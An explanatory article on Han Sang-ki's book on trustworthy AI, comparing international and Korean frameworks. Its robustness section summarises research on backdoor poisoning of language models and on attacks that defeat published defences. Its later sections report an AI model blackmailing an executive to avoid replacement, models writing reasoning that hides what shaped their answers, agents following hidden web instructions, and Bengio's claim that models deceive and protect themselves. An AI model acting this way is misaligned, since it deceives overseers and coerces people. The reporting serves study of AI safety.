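# Han Sang-ki's book on trustworthy AI (신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능)

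## Who is Han Sang-ki, and what did "trustworthy AI" mean when he wrote?

*신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능* ("Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence") is a Korean-language book by Han Sang-ki (한상기), a technology writer and consultant. Trustworthy AI is usually described as having five properties. A system is fair if it does not unjustifiably disadvantage people because of the group they belong to, and explainable if people can get an accurate and understandable reason for its output. It is robust if it keeps working correctly under errors, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attack. Accountability requires identifiable people or organisations to answer for what the system does and to remedy harm, and privacy means protecting personal data, including data that a trained model might leak.

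Cloud Nine (클라우드나인) probably published the book in 2021, when Han headed a consultancy called TechFrontier (테크프론티어). No catalogue entry or publisher's page has been found to confirm these details or to supply the subtitle, the length, later editions or an account of Han's training. The date matters most because it determines which official documents Han could have used. In 2021 the European Union had guidelines and a draft law, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes South Korea, had a set of principles. The United States had rules for its own agencies, but the American framework that people now cite most often did not yet exist.

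### A loose term

"Trustworthy AI" was already an official phrase in Korea that year. It appears in the title of the government's draft strategy of 13 May 2021, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)*, credited to 관계부처 합동 ("relevant ministries jointly"). The strategy defines trustworthiness as a standard of value for dealing with AI's built-in risks and technical limits and for preventing harm as its use spreads. It gives two examples of such limits. AI that learns patterns from examples is opaque, because nobody wrote the rules it follows, and it takes on any bias in its training data.

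The ministries listed the usual components of trustworthy AI as safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness. The list includes three of Han's five components but not accountability or privacy, though the Korean wording allows for others. The same list appeared again that November in Asia Business Daily's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*, a report on a meeting about the strategy's follow-up measures.

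The ministries' definition also calls trustworthiness a core value for making users more willing to accept AI. This is odd, because people may willingly use an untrustworthy system or avoid a trustworthy one. A government that wants wide adoption has a reason to blur the difference between accepting AI and having good grounds to accept it.

The vocabulary did not settle afterwards either. Writing after the 2023 and 2024 AI safety summits, 유, 노 and 조 found in *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("The Concept and Scope of AI Safety") that policy discussions still mixed up trustworthiness, ethics, robustness, safety and "responsible AI". Two lists of "trustworthy AI" properties with the same title can therefore differ in scope, and a shared word is weak evidence that one writer took it from another.

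### Europe's seven requirements

The fullest statement of what trustworthy AI meant that was available in 2021 was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a European Commission expert group published in April 2019. The group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, but deal mainly with ethics and robustness.

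The document works downwards from the abstract. It starts with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", the group's word for openness about how a system works and what it is for. From these it derives seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system, and someone can step in or overrule it.
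2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attack, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate and reproducible results.
3. Privacy and data governance: this covers the quality of data and access to them as well as their protection.
4. Transparency: developers keep records, can explain decisions, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use the system.
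6. Societal and environmental well-being: the effects to consider include energy use and damage to democratic debate.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The requirements come with a list of questions for developers to ask themselves. The group tested a first version with companies and published the final one in July 2020. The *Trustworthy AI development guidebook*, from Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), records its release alongside that of the OECD's principles in May 2019.

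Four of Han's five properties closely match items on the European list of seven, and the fifth, explainability, is part of transparency on that list. Han does not list human oversight or the wider effects on society and the environment as separate properties. The similarities do not show that he worked from the European list.

The guidelines acknowledge that the principles can conflict. They give the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime but relies on surveillance that infringes on liberty and data protection. They also acknowledge that a developer cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases, the guidelines call for other measures, such as records that let an outsider trace and audit the system, in proportion to the harm a wrong output could do.

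Within days, Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, attacked the result in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He wrote that only people can be trustworthy, not machines, and that industry had invented "trustworthy AI" as a marketing story. He had worked on a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The final text softened these to "critical concerns".

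His conceptual point is right, but it weakens the case for the term less than he thought. If "trustworthy" is shorthand for "people have good grounds to rely on it", the word fits a bridge as well as a person. But the shorthand can hide who built the thing and who bears the consequences when it fails. 정 and 유 (2021) make a similar point in *인간과 인공지능(AI)의 공존을 위한 사회·윤리적 쟁점*, a policy brief from a Korean state research institute, when they write that AI ethics concerns the ethics of humans and not of the AI itself. Of the items on these lists, accountability addresses this worry most directly.

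His complaint about red lines remained relevant. The guidelines were not binding, but on 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that would bind companies across the EU. The draft opened with bans on social scoring by public authorities and on manipulation that works below people's awareness and causes harm. It also banned the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions.

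The tier below the bans covered "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets credit. For these uses, the draft turned several of the 2019 requirements into legal duties. Providers would have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and technical documents, and give users enough information to interpret the output. They would also have to design for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A third tier required only disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

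In 2021 the EU AI Act was still a proposal that parliament and governments had yet to negotiate. It became law three years later and entered into force in August 2024, according to 유 and colleagues. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The OECD and Washington

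The OECD's principles are shorter and reached more governments. The organisation adopted them in May 2019 as a Recommendation, a type of text that carries political weight and no legal force. Its 36 members signed up, as did six other countries, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. There are five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
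- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD's five principles largely overlap with Han's properties. The first principle, on what AI is for, has no equivalent among his. Privacy, which he counts separately, appears in the 2019 text within a list of values under the second principle, alongside dignity, equality and labour rights. When the OECD revised the Recommendation in May 2024, it added privacy to that principle's title. The revision also added language on misinformation and on people's ability to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly.

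These principles circulated in Korean business as well as in ministries. One example is 김 (2021), *IBM Watson을 활용한 신뢰가능한 AI 모니터링 및 효율적 개선방안 제시*, an April 2021 slide deck by a technical specialist at IBM's Korean sales arm. It lists all five principles in Korean before presenting IBM's monitoring product. The deck first raises two problems: whether anyone can explain an algorithm's result, and whether the result discriminates against a group. As a sales document, it proves little about the principles themselves, but it does show that by then a vendor expected Korean customers to worry about fairness and explainability.

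The American texts applied more narrowly but had more force where they applied. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five principles for its own use of AI, in combat and outside it, which required systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. "Traceable" meant that staff should understand the technology and that its data sources and design should be open to audit. "Governable", the only one without a close match in Han's five, meant that the department must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. The principles were policy for the department and its staff and gave outsiders no rights. The department wrote them into its revised directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023.

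Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in December 2020, did something similar for civilian agencies. It set out nine principles, including that AI should be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable, regularly monitored and accountable. The order bound the agencies, but it excluded defence and national security uses and created no right that a citizen could enforce in court. Most practically, it required each agency to inventory its AI uses and publish what it could. Congress made the inventories a statutory requirement in December 2022.

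NIST, the US standards institute, took up a question that the lists mostly skip, namely what counts as an explanation. Its draft report of August 2020, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, breaks the idea into parts:

- The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- The people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- The explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at the output.
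- The system operates only within the conditions it was designed for, or when it has enough confidence in its answer.

The second and third principles can conflict. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the customer is told "income too low". If the model in fact relied on the customer's postcode, that explanation is easy to understand but false. A full account of the model's arithmetic would be accurate, but almost no one could use it. NIST also separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong answer. NIST's example for the fourth principle is a bird-species classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird.

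The institute's better-known *AI Risk Management Framework* came out in January 2023. It is voluntary and names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. If Han's book did appear in 2021, the framework cannot be the source of his five similar properties, because NIST only began asking the public what it should contain in July of that year. Korea's TTA at least tried to influence the framework, attaching its own guidebook to comments it sent NIST on the second draft.

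### Iruda

A chatbot, rather than any of these documents, made AI's trustworthiness a subject of public debate in Korea. In late December 2020, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda (이루다) on Facebook Messenger, with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. About 750,000 people talked to it within about three weeks.

Some users tried to draw Iruda into sexual conversations and swapped tips on how to do it. Others posted its replies about minorities. When asked about lesbians, Iruda replied that it really hated them and found them disgusting. It also made contemptuous remarks about disabled people and Black people. Then users noticed what looked like real names and addresses in its messages. Scatter Lab apologised and took the service down in the second week of January 2021.

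The names came from private conversations on KakaoTalk, Korea's dominant messenger. People had uploaded these conversations to Scatter Lab's apps, including Science of Love (연애의 과학), to get an estimate of how much the other person liked them. The company trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion of the messages, from some 600,000 users. Iruda replied by picking from around 100 million stored sentences written by women in their twenties, so a user could receive, word for word, something a real woman had typed to her boyfriend. The boyfriend's messages were also in the training data, even though he had never signed up for the apps.

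Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ruled against Scatter Lab on 28 April 2021, a week after the European Commission proposed its AI Act. Scatter Lab argued that its users had agreed to this use of their messages because the apps' privacy policy mentioned the "development of new services". The regulator disagreed. It reasoned that people who log in to an app about dating could not have expected the company to use their messages to build a chatbot, so this use went beyond the purpose for which the company had collected them. It also found that Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages, and had gathered data from about 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent. The company had also posted a sample of conversations, including some real first names, on GitHub, a public site for sharing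 code.

The penalties came to 103.3 million won, a little over $90,000 at the time. They were small compared with the fines proposed in Europe, but this was the first time the regulator had punished a company for how it handled personal data in an AI system. The ruling covered data protection and did not address Iruda's remarks about minorities. Fifteen days later, the government ministries jointly responsible for the national strategy (관계부처 합동) listed the chatbot first among the incidents that had prompted it, ahead of a deepfake of Barack Obama and a "psychopath" AI that MIT researchers had built as a demonstration.

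## What does the book say makes an AI system trustworthy?

Iruda exposed private messages and insulted minorities, so it failed on at least privacy and fairness, two of the five properties linked to Han's book. We don't know how Han argues for the five, because no contents page, preface, excerpt or interview about the book has been found. The five-part division may be someone else's summary.

In *AI war* (2023), a later book, Han interviews Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver, a Korean internet company. The publisher introduces Han as a first-generation Korean AI researcher who studied the subject in the 1980s. Han's questions cover topics including opaque AI, leaks of personal information and responsibility for copyright infringement, but they are weak evidence of his own position. The problems and methods that go with the five properties come from a large research literature,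 and Han may not agree with it.

### Fairness

A model that learns from past decisions also learns any prejudice in them. Kim Yong-dai (김용대), a statistician at Seoul National University, gave examples at an October 2025 seminar on AI bias: software for screening résumés and approving credit cards disadvantaged people by race or sex, and language models linked doctors with men and nurses with women.

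Old prejudice is only one source of bias. Kim Hyo-eun (2021), in *인공지능 편향식별의 공정성 기준과 완화* ("Fairness Criteria for Identifying AI Bias, and Its Mitigation"), argues that bias can enter at each stage of building a system. One stage is choosing what to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that picked US patients for extra care. It used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software ranked Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised their share of those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%.

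An auditor measures fairness by comparing how a system treats different groups, and this can be done in several ways. Kim Yong-dai cites COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, because it gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white ones. That difference alone does not show whether COMPAS was unfair, since the groups' recorded reoffending rates also differed. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made a stronger case in *Machine Bias*, using Florida records. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white ones as higher risk. The vendor replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

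Both sides could be right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people flagged as risky who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the software wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders it misses. If p differs between two groups while PPV and FNR are the same, FPR must differ too. This holds for every useful predictor except one that never wrongly flags anyone.

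Definitions of fairness can conflict even when predictions are perfect, as an invented example (not Han's) shows. Two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, and 50 people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. The employer can rank everyone correctly. If it hires the best 40 from each group, the selection rates are equal, but it has hired 80% of the qualified people in A and 100% of those in B, plus ten unqualified people from B. If it hires exactly the qualified people, the selection rates are 50% and 30%. US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of possible discrimination. Group B's rate is 60% of group A's, so an employer that hired purely on merit might have to justify its test.

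Which outcome is fairer depends partly on why fewer people in B are qualified, and on whether the employer's idea of "qualified" is sound. Kim Hyo-eun likewise thinks that the right mix of criteria depends on the use. Developers can correct the training data, the model or its predictions, but she warns that none of these removes bias completely and that they must balance the correction against accuracy. She adds that even an auditor with unlimited access to an algorithm would struggle to say conclusively whether it is biased. An auditor with the right data can calculate any one measure, but it is much harder to show that it is the right measure.

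### Explainability

Deep neural networks provide few clues about how they reach an output. In *인공지능 시스템의 신뢰성 확보를 위한 설명가능 인공지능 기술 동향* ("Trends in Explainable AI for Securing the Trustworthiness of AI Systems"), Kim Geun-hyeong (2021) considered this most serious in uses such as credit approval, network intrusion detection and automated defence. He counted the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 among new laws on the problem.

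The American text was a bill that Congress never passed, and lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it does, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

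One way to meet such a demand is to explain individual decisions afterwards, without changing the model. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's output for similar applicants. The weights are the explanation. They might show that low income counted heavily against the loan and that a long time in the same job counted slightly in favour.

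The weighted sum still only imitates the model, and a dishonest developer can exploit that. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real people's data. When it detected LIME's artificial copies, it applied a harmless rule instead, so LIME's explanations pointed to that rule.

*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues for models that people can read. Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a good argument for using readable models on criminal records, loan applications and other data that fit in a table, but nobody has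 found a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. Readable rules are also not necessarily fair, and many people would object to one that singles out young men.

### Robustness

Small changes can make an accurate model mislabel an image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see, each in the direction that most increased the model's error. The model labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames.

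Attackers can also plant material in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The number needed barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much text. This is worrying because 250 web pages are easy to write. But gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and a more harmful effect might take more documents.

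Developers measure robustness by attacking their own models and reporting the accuracy that remains. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attack into training:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training picture x with label y, the procedure finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the error L. It then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that error. On a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary model was right 95% of the time on clean pictures and 3.5% of the time under a strong attack. Training with this procedure lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 87% but raised accuracy under attack to 46%.

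Such scores cover only the attacks that testers tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defences for language models and got past most of them over 90% of the time. The papers that originally presented these defences had mostly reported near-zero attack success rates.

### Accountability

Accountability is a property of the people and companies around a system, so there is no score for it. The developer, the company that deployed the system or the person using it may have caused a harm, and each can blame the others. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not correctly identified her or predicted her path, Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors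 declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Deployers are sometimes liable for their AI systems' errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

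The sum was only about C$800, and the evidence was simple because the passenger had a screenshot. Someone turned down by a credit model has no such record and would have to prove a fault inside a system that only the company can examine. Logs, test records and outside audits can help if the injured person can get them. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

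In *인공지능(AI) 기반 신용평가 시스템(CSS) 규제 방향 연구* ("A Study on the Direction of Regulation for AI-based Credit Scoring Systems"), 장 calls for stronger remedies for applicants and a larger role for human credit assessors. Applicants can argue with a human assessor, but the Tempe case shows the risk of adding a person who has little control over the system and takes most of the blame when it fails.

### Privacy

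Iruda picked its replies from stored sentences, so it was bound to repeat private ones. Models that compose new text can also leak private information. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came word for word from the training data. One gave a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address.

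Removing names and repeated passages before training reduces the risk without putting a limit on it. Differential privacy does set a limit. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding one person's data can barely change the probability of any result, so the finished model reveals little about that person. The number ε sets the limit on that change, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The probability can rise by about 11% when ε = 0.1 and almost 3,000-fold when ε = 8, so the formal guarantee at ε = 8 is very weak. To train a model this way, developers limit how much each example can change the weights and then add random noise.

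The noise reduces accuracy. Google's VaultGemma, a language model released in September 2025 with ε = 2, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than each person, so someone whose details appear in many documents gets less protection.

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that differential privacy reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples in the training data. Privacy can also conflict with fairness in lending. AI can widen access to finance, but 장 warns that scoring people with little credit history on their non-financial data intrudes on their private lives and may lead to unjust discrimination. A lender that holds no data on its applicants' ethnicity will find it hard to check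 whether its model discriminates by ethnicity.

### What the list omits

Each of the five has a counterpart on most of the official lists from Europe, the OECD and the United States.

| Property | EU expert group, 2019 | OECD, 2019 | US Defense Department, 2020 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | Equitable | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
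| Explainability | Part of transparency | Transparency and explainability | Traceable | Explainable and interpretable |
| Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Reliable | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Responsible | Accountable and transparent |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Within human-centred values | Not listed | Privacy-enhanced |
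| *Human oversight* | Human agency and oversight | Within human-centred values | Governable | Not a separate item |
| *Social and environmental effects* | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Not listed | Not a separate item |

Han may discuss the last two subjects without counting them as properties. For instance, his 2023 conversation with Ha covered AI's energy use and the climate.

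Human oversight can be treated as separate from accountability, although one could argue that accountability already includes it. Oversight lets a person step in before harm happens, while accountability mostly works afterward, when someone has to explain and pay. Anuj Ashok Potdar's opening chapter of *Trustworthy AI Systems* names six principles, which are close to the usual five plus human oversight. Korea's guideline for operators of high-impact AI also makes oversight a separate duty.

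Leaving out social effects is easier to defend. A developer can test one system for leaks or biased errors, but no test of a single system shows how it will affect employment. The omission is still large. In August 2026, Korean government ministries jointly (관계부처 합동) issued national AI ethics principles, whose preamble lists several new concerns: over-reliance on AI, weaker human autonomy, fair payment for data and creative work, changes in jobs, disinformation, and the burden on the environment and future generations. None of these fits neatly under the five properties. But the preamble was describing newly emerging problems, so it would naturally include concerns that older lists had missed.

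### Newer models and agents

Explainability has changed a good deal since 2021, because researchers can now trace some of what happens inside a large language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook would, which was easy to understand but wrong. Their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it missed part of the computation.

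Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this easier kind of explanation can leave out what changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Neither line of research yet offers much to a loan applicant, who needs a reliable reason for one decision.

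AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a harder test for the list. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, devoted a 2025 keynote to them. According to a summary by a lab at Jeonbuk National University, he said that the length of tasks AI can plan had been doubling every seven months, and more recently every four. He also said that researchers had seen models deceive people and act to protect themselves. In his view, an AI can do harm only if it has both the intention and the capability. Because it is hard to stop capability from growing, he would try to remove the intention.

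The five properties cover some of what can go wrong with an agent. An agent that follows hidden instructions in a web page fails on robustness, and if it then emails out customer records, it fails on privacy too. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal fits the five less clearly. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But nobody had attacked the model or corrupted its data, and its reasoning was often easy to follow. The Defense Department's "governable" describes what was missing better than any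 of the five does.

One could defend the list by saying that its properties are goals, and that the methods for reaching them can change. This defense works well for explainability, since tracing the internal pathways of a large language model is a new way to pursue an aim that people already had in 2021. It works less well for agents, because the power to stop one is a separate goal, not a new method of making it fair or private. Adding human control as a sixth property would be simpler than expanding robustness so that "working correctly" includes accepting correction. Robustness would then include almost anything a developer wants from an AI system, and it would no longer be clear what to test.

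## Whom was the book for, and how was it received in Korea?

Han's intended readers are unknown. They were probably managers and general readers rather than engineers, but this is only a guess based on the probable publisher, Cloud Nine, which is a commercial house. The government was addressing several audiences that year. According to Asia Business Daily, the seminar of 23 November 2021 sought comments on three drafts: a checklist for examining one's own AI ethics, a guidebook for developers, and a general text for teaching AI ethics. A book for lay readers could have served as background to any of the three.

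Most of the material on trustworthy AI was foreign, and much of it was in English. Korean readers could already learn that it existed from the government's strategy, which had a section on developments at home and abroad. But a book had room to compare the documents and explain which ones a Korean company could ignore. The EU's data protection law already applied to Korean firms that offered goods or services to people in Europe, and the draft AI Act would have covered foreign firms selling AI systems there.

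Kim Hyo-eun made this practical case two years later in *인공지능 편향의 식별과 조정 기술* ("Techniques for Identifying and Adjusting AI Bias"). She told Korean companies that build or use AI to expect pressure over bias and transparency from domestic and foreign policy. Korea's standards agency had issued a national standard on AI ethics on 14 June 2023, the day the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act.

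Foreign material can miss problems that matter to Korean readers. On fairness, for example, the best-known American cases concern race. A Korean employer who copied audits designed for those cases might never check whether its software penalises applicants from a particular region, even though Korean law forbids employers to ask applicants for their birthplace, marital status or parents' occupations. It would be useful to know whether Han adapted the foreign material to such cases.

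No review of the book has turned up in the newspapers or the trade press, nor has any prize, recommended-reading list, citation or invitation to a hearing connected with it. This is weak evidence that the book was neglected, because a web search can easily miss citations in Korean journals and policy reports.

The surviving praise is for books published after the 2021 one, and it comes from a publisher, so it isn't independent. The blurb for *AI War 2.0* (2025), which credits Ha Jung-woo and Han, says that their 2023 book caused a huge stir in Korean policy and industry circles. It also lists prominent people who recommend the sequel, including the head of the chipmaker SK Hynix and a member of the National Assembly.

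### The strategy and the guidebook

The government's May 2021 strategy has the same title as Han's book, plus two words meaning "realisation strategy". The shared phrase was too common to show a connection, and either the book or the strategy could have come first, since the book's month of publication is unknown.

The joint ministries (관계부처 합동) planned ten tasks in technology, regulation and ethics, to be carried out by 2025. They were cautious about regulating high-risk AI. They wanted companies to tell people in advance when a service used such AI, but put off deciding whether people should also be able to refuse it, demand an explanation or object to the result. They said they would first watch foreign legislation and weigh the effect on industry. Those are the rights that someone rejected by a credit model would need most. With those rights in place, explainability and accountability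 would have started to cost companies money.

The science ministry and TTA's *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* ("2022 Trustworthy AI Development Guidebook (Draft)") turned the strategy into instructions for engineers, who could choose those that suited their product and circumstances. In the English version that TTA sent to NIST, the requirements follow the stages of a project, starting with planning and design, then data collection and processing. The guidebook asks developers, for example, to look for bias in the training data, defend the model against attack and give users an explanation they can understand.

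Organising the work by stage suits engineers better than organising it by property. A developer cleaning a dataset can deal with bias and corrupted records at the same time, while a chapter on fairness would cover only bias. But no stage is dedicated to accountability, so a team can complete every step without deciding who will compensate an injured customer.

The guidebook took its headings from Korea's AI ethics standards of December 2020, which contain three basic principles and ten requirements. It kept the four requirements that its writers thought engineers could check: respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. Privacy was among the six it dropped. The probable reason is one given in the hiring edition, *2024 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서*, which covers technical measures and refers readers to other agencies' guides for legal matters such as personal data and copyright.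 The privacy regulator had published its own AI checklist in May 2021, a month after it penalised Iruda's maker.

The closest Korean match to Han's five properties is in KCA's *Hot Clips*, an English-language bulletin from the Korea Communications Agency that dates from about 2022. Its list includes all five: explanation, transparency, accountability, fairness, safety and robustness, and the protection of personal information. The bulletin links Korea's work to proposals from the European Commission and UNESCO and to efforts at the OECD and the international standards bodies. These sources are enough to explain the bulletin's list without Han's book, and they could explain his list as well.

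### The AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, with provisions on research, data centres and help for small companies. Its main duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it.

The Act's broadest duty is disclosure. A company must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated output. If the output is a realistic fake image, voice or video, the label must be clearly noticeable. The Act does not require someone who only uses a tool to make a fake to label it.

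"High-impact" AI means systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, energy, hiring, loan assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and document what they did. They must also be ready to explain a result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training, as far as technically feasible. Companies can often argue that such explanations are not feasible for the largest neural networks.

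A third set of duties applies to the most powerful models. Their developers must identify and reduce risks over the model's whole life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. A government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, along with other conditions. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same figure of 10²⁶ to decide which developers had to report to the US government. This is much better evidence of borrowing than a shared word like "fairness", since there is no obvious reason for two governments to arrive at that number independently.

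| Property | Strategy, 2021 | Guidebook, 2022 | AI Basic Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Listed | Respect for diversity | No separate duty; providers of high-impact AI should try to assess effects on basic rights |
| Explainability | Listed, as is transparency | Transparency | Explanations for high-impact AI where feasible |
| Robustness | Listed, as is safety | Safety | Risk management for high-impact AI and the most powerful models |
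| Accountability | Not listed | Accountability | Documents, human supervision and user protection |
| Privacy | Not listed | Not a separate heading | Left mainly to the data protection law |

The Act is strongest on safety and disclosure and weakest on fairness. A lender could label and document its credit model and put a person in charge of it, and the model could still disadvantage a group without good reason. Other laws fill part of this gap. Since March 2024, Korea's data protection law has let people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights, or ask for an explanation of it. This partly provides what the 2021 strategy had postponed, although a company can avoid the right of refusal by giving an employee a real part in the decision.

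Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, objected that the Act protects the wrong people. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system counts as its "user", so the explanations and safeguards owed to users may never reach the patient or the borrower. Under the Act's principles, "affected persons" should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but a principle is harder to enforce than a duty. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

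### Han's later books

Han's later work gives little evidence of whether he changed his mind. One section of *AI war*, the 2023 book of interviews, discusses whether a halt to AI development would really stop it. The question was topical because an open letter that March had called for a six-month pause, but the answer in the book comes from Ha, not Han. Ha recalled that genetic engineers had agreed in 1975 to halt some experiments until they had safety guidelines, and pointed out that AI researchers had already adopted 23 principles in 2017. He responded to the proposed pause by appealing to the standards of trustworthy AI, suggesting a check on whether developers were following the existing guidelines and privacy rules.

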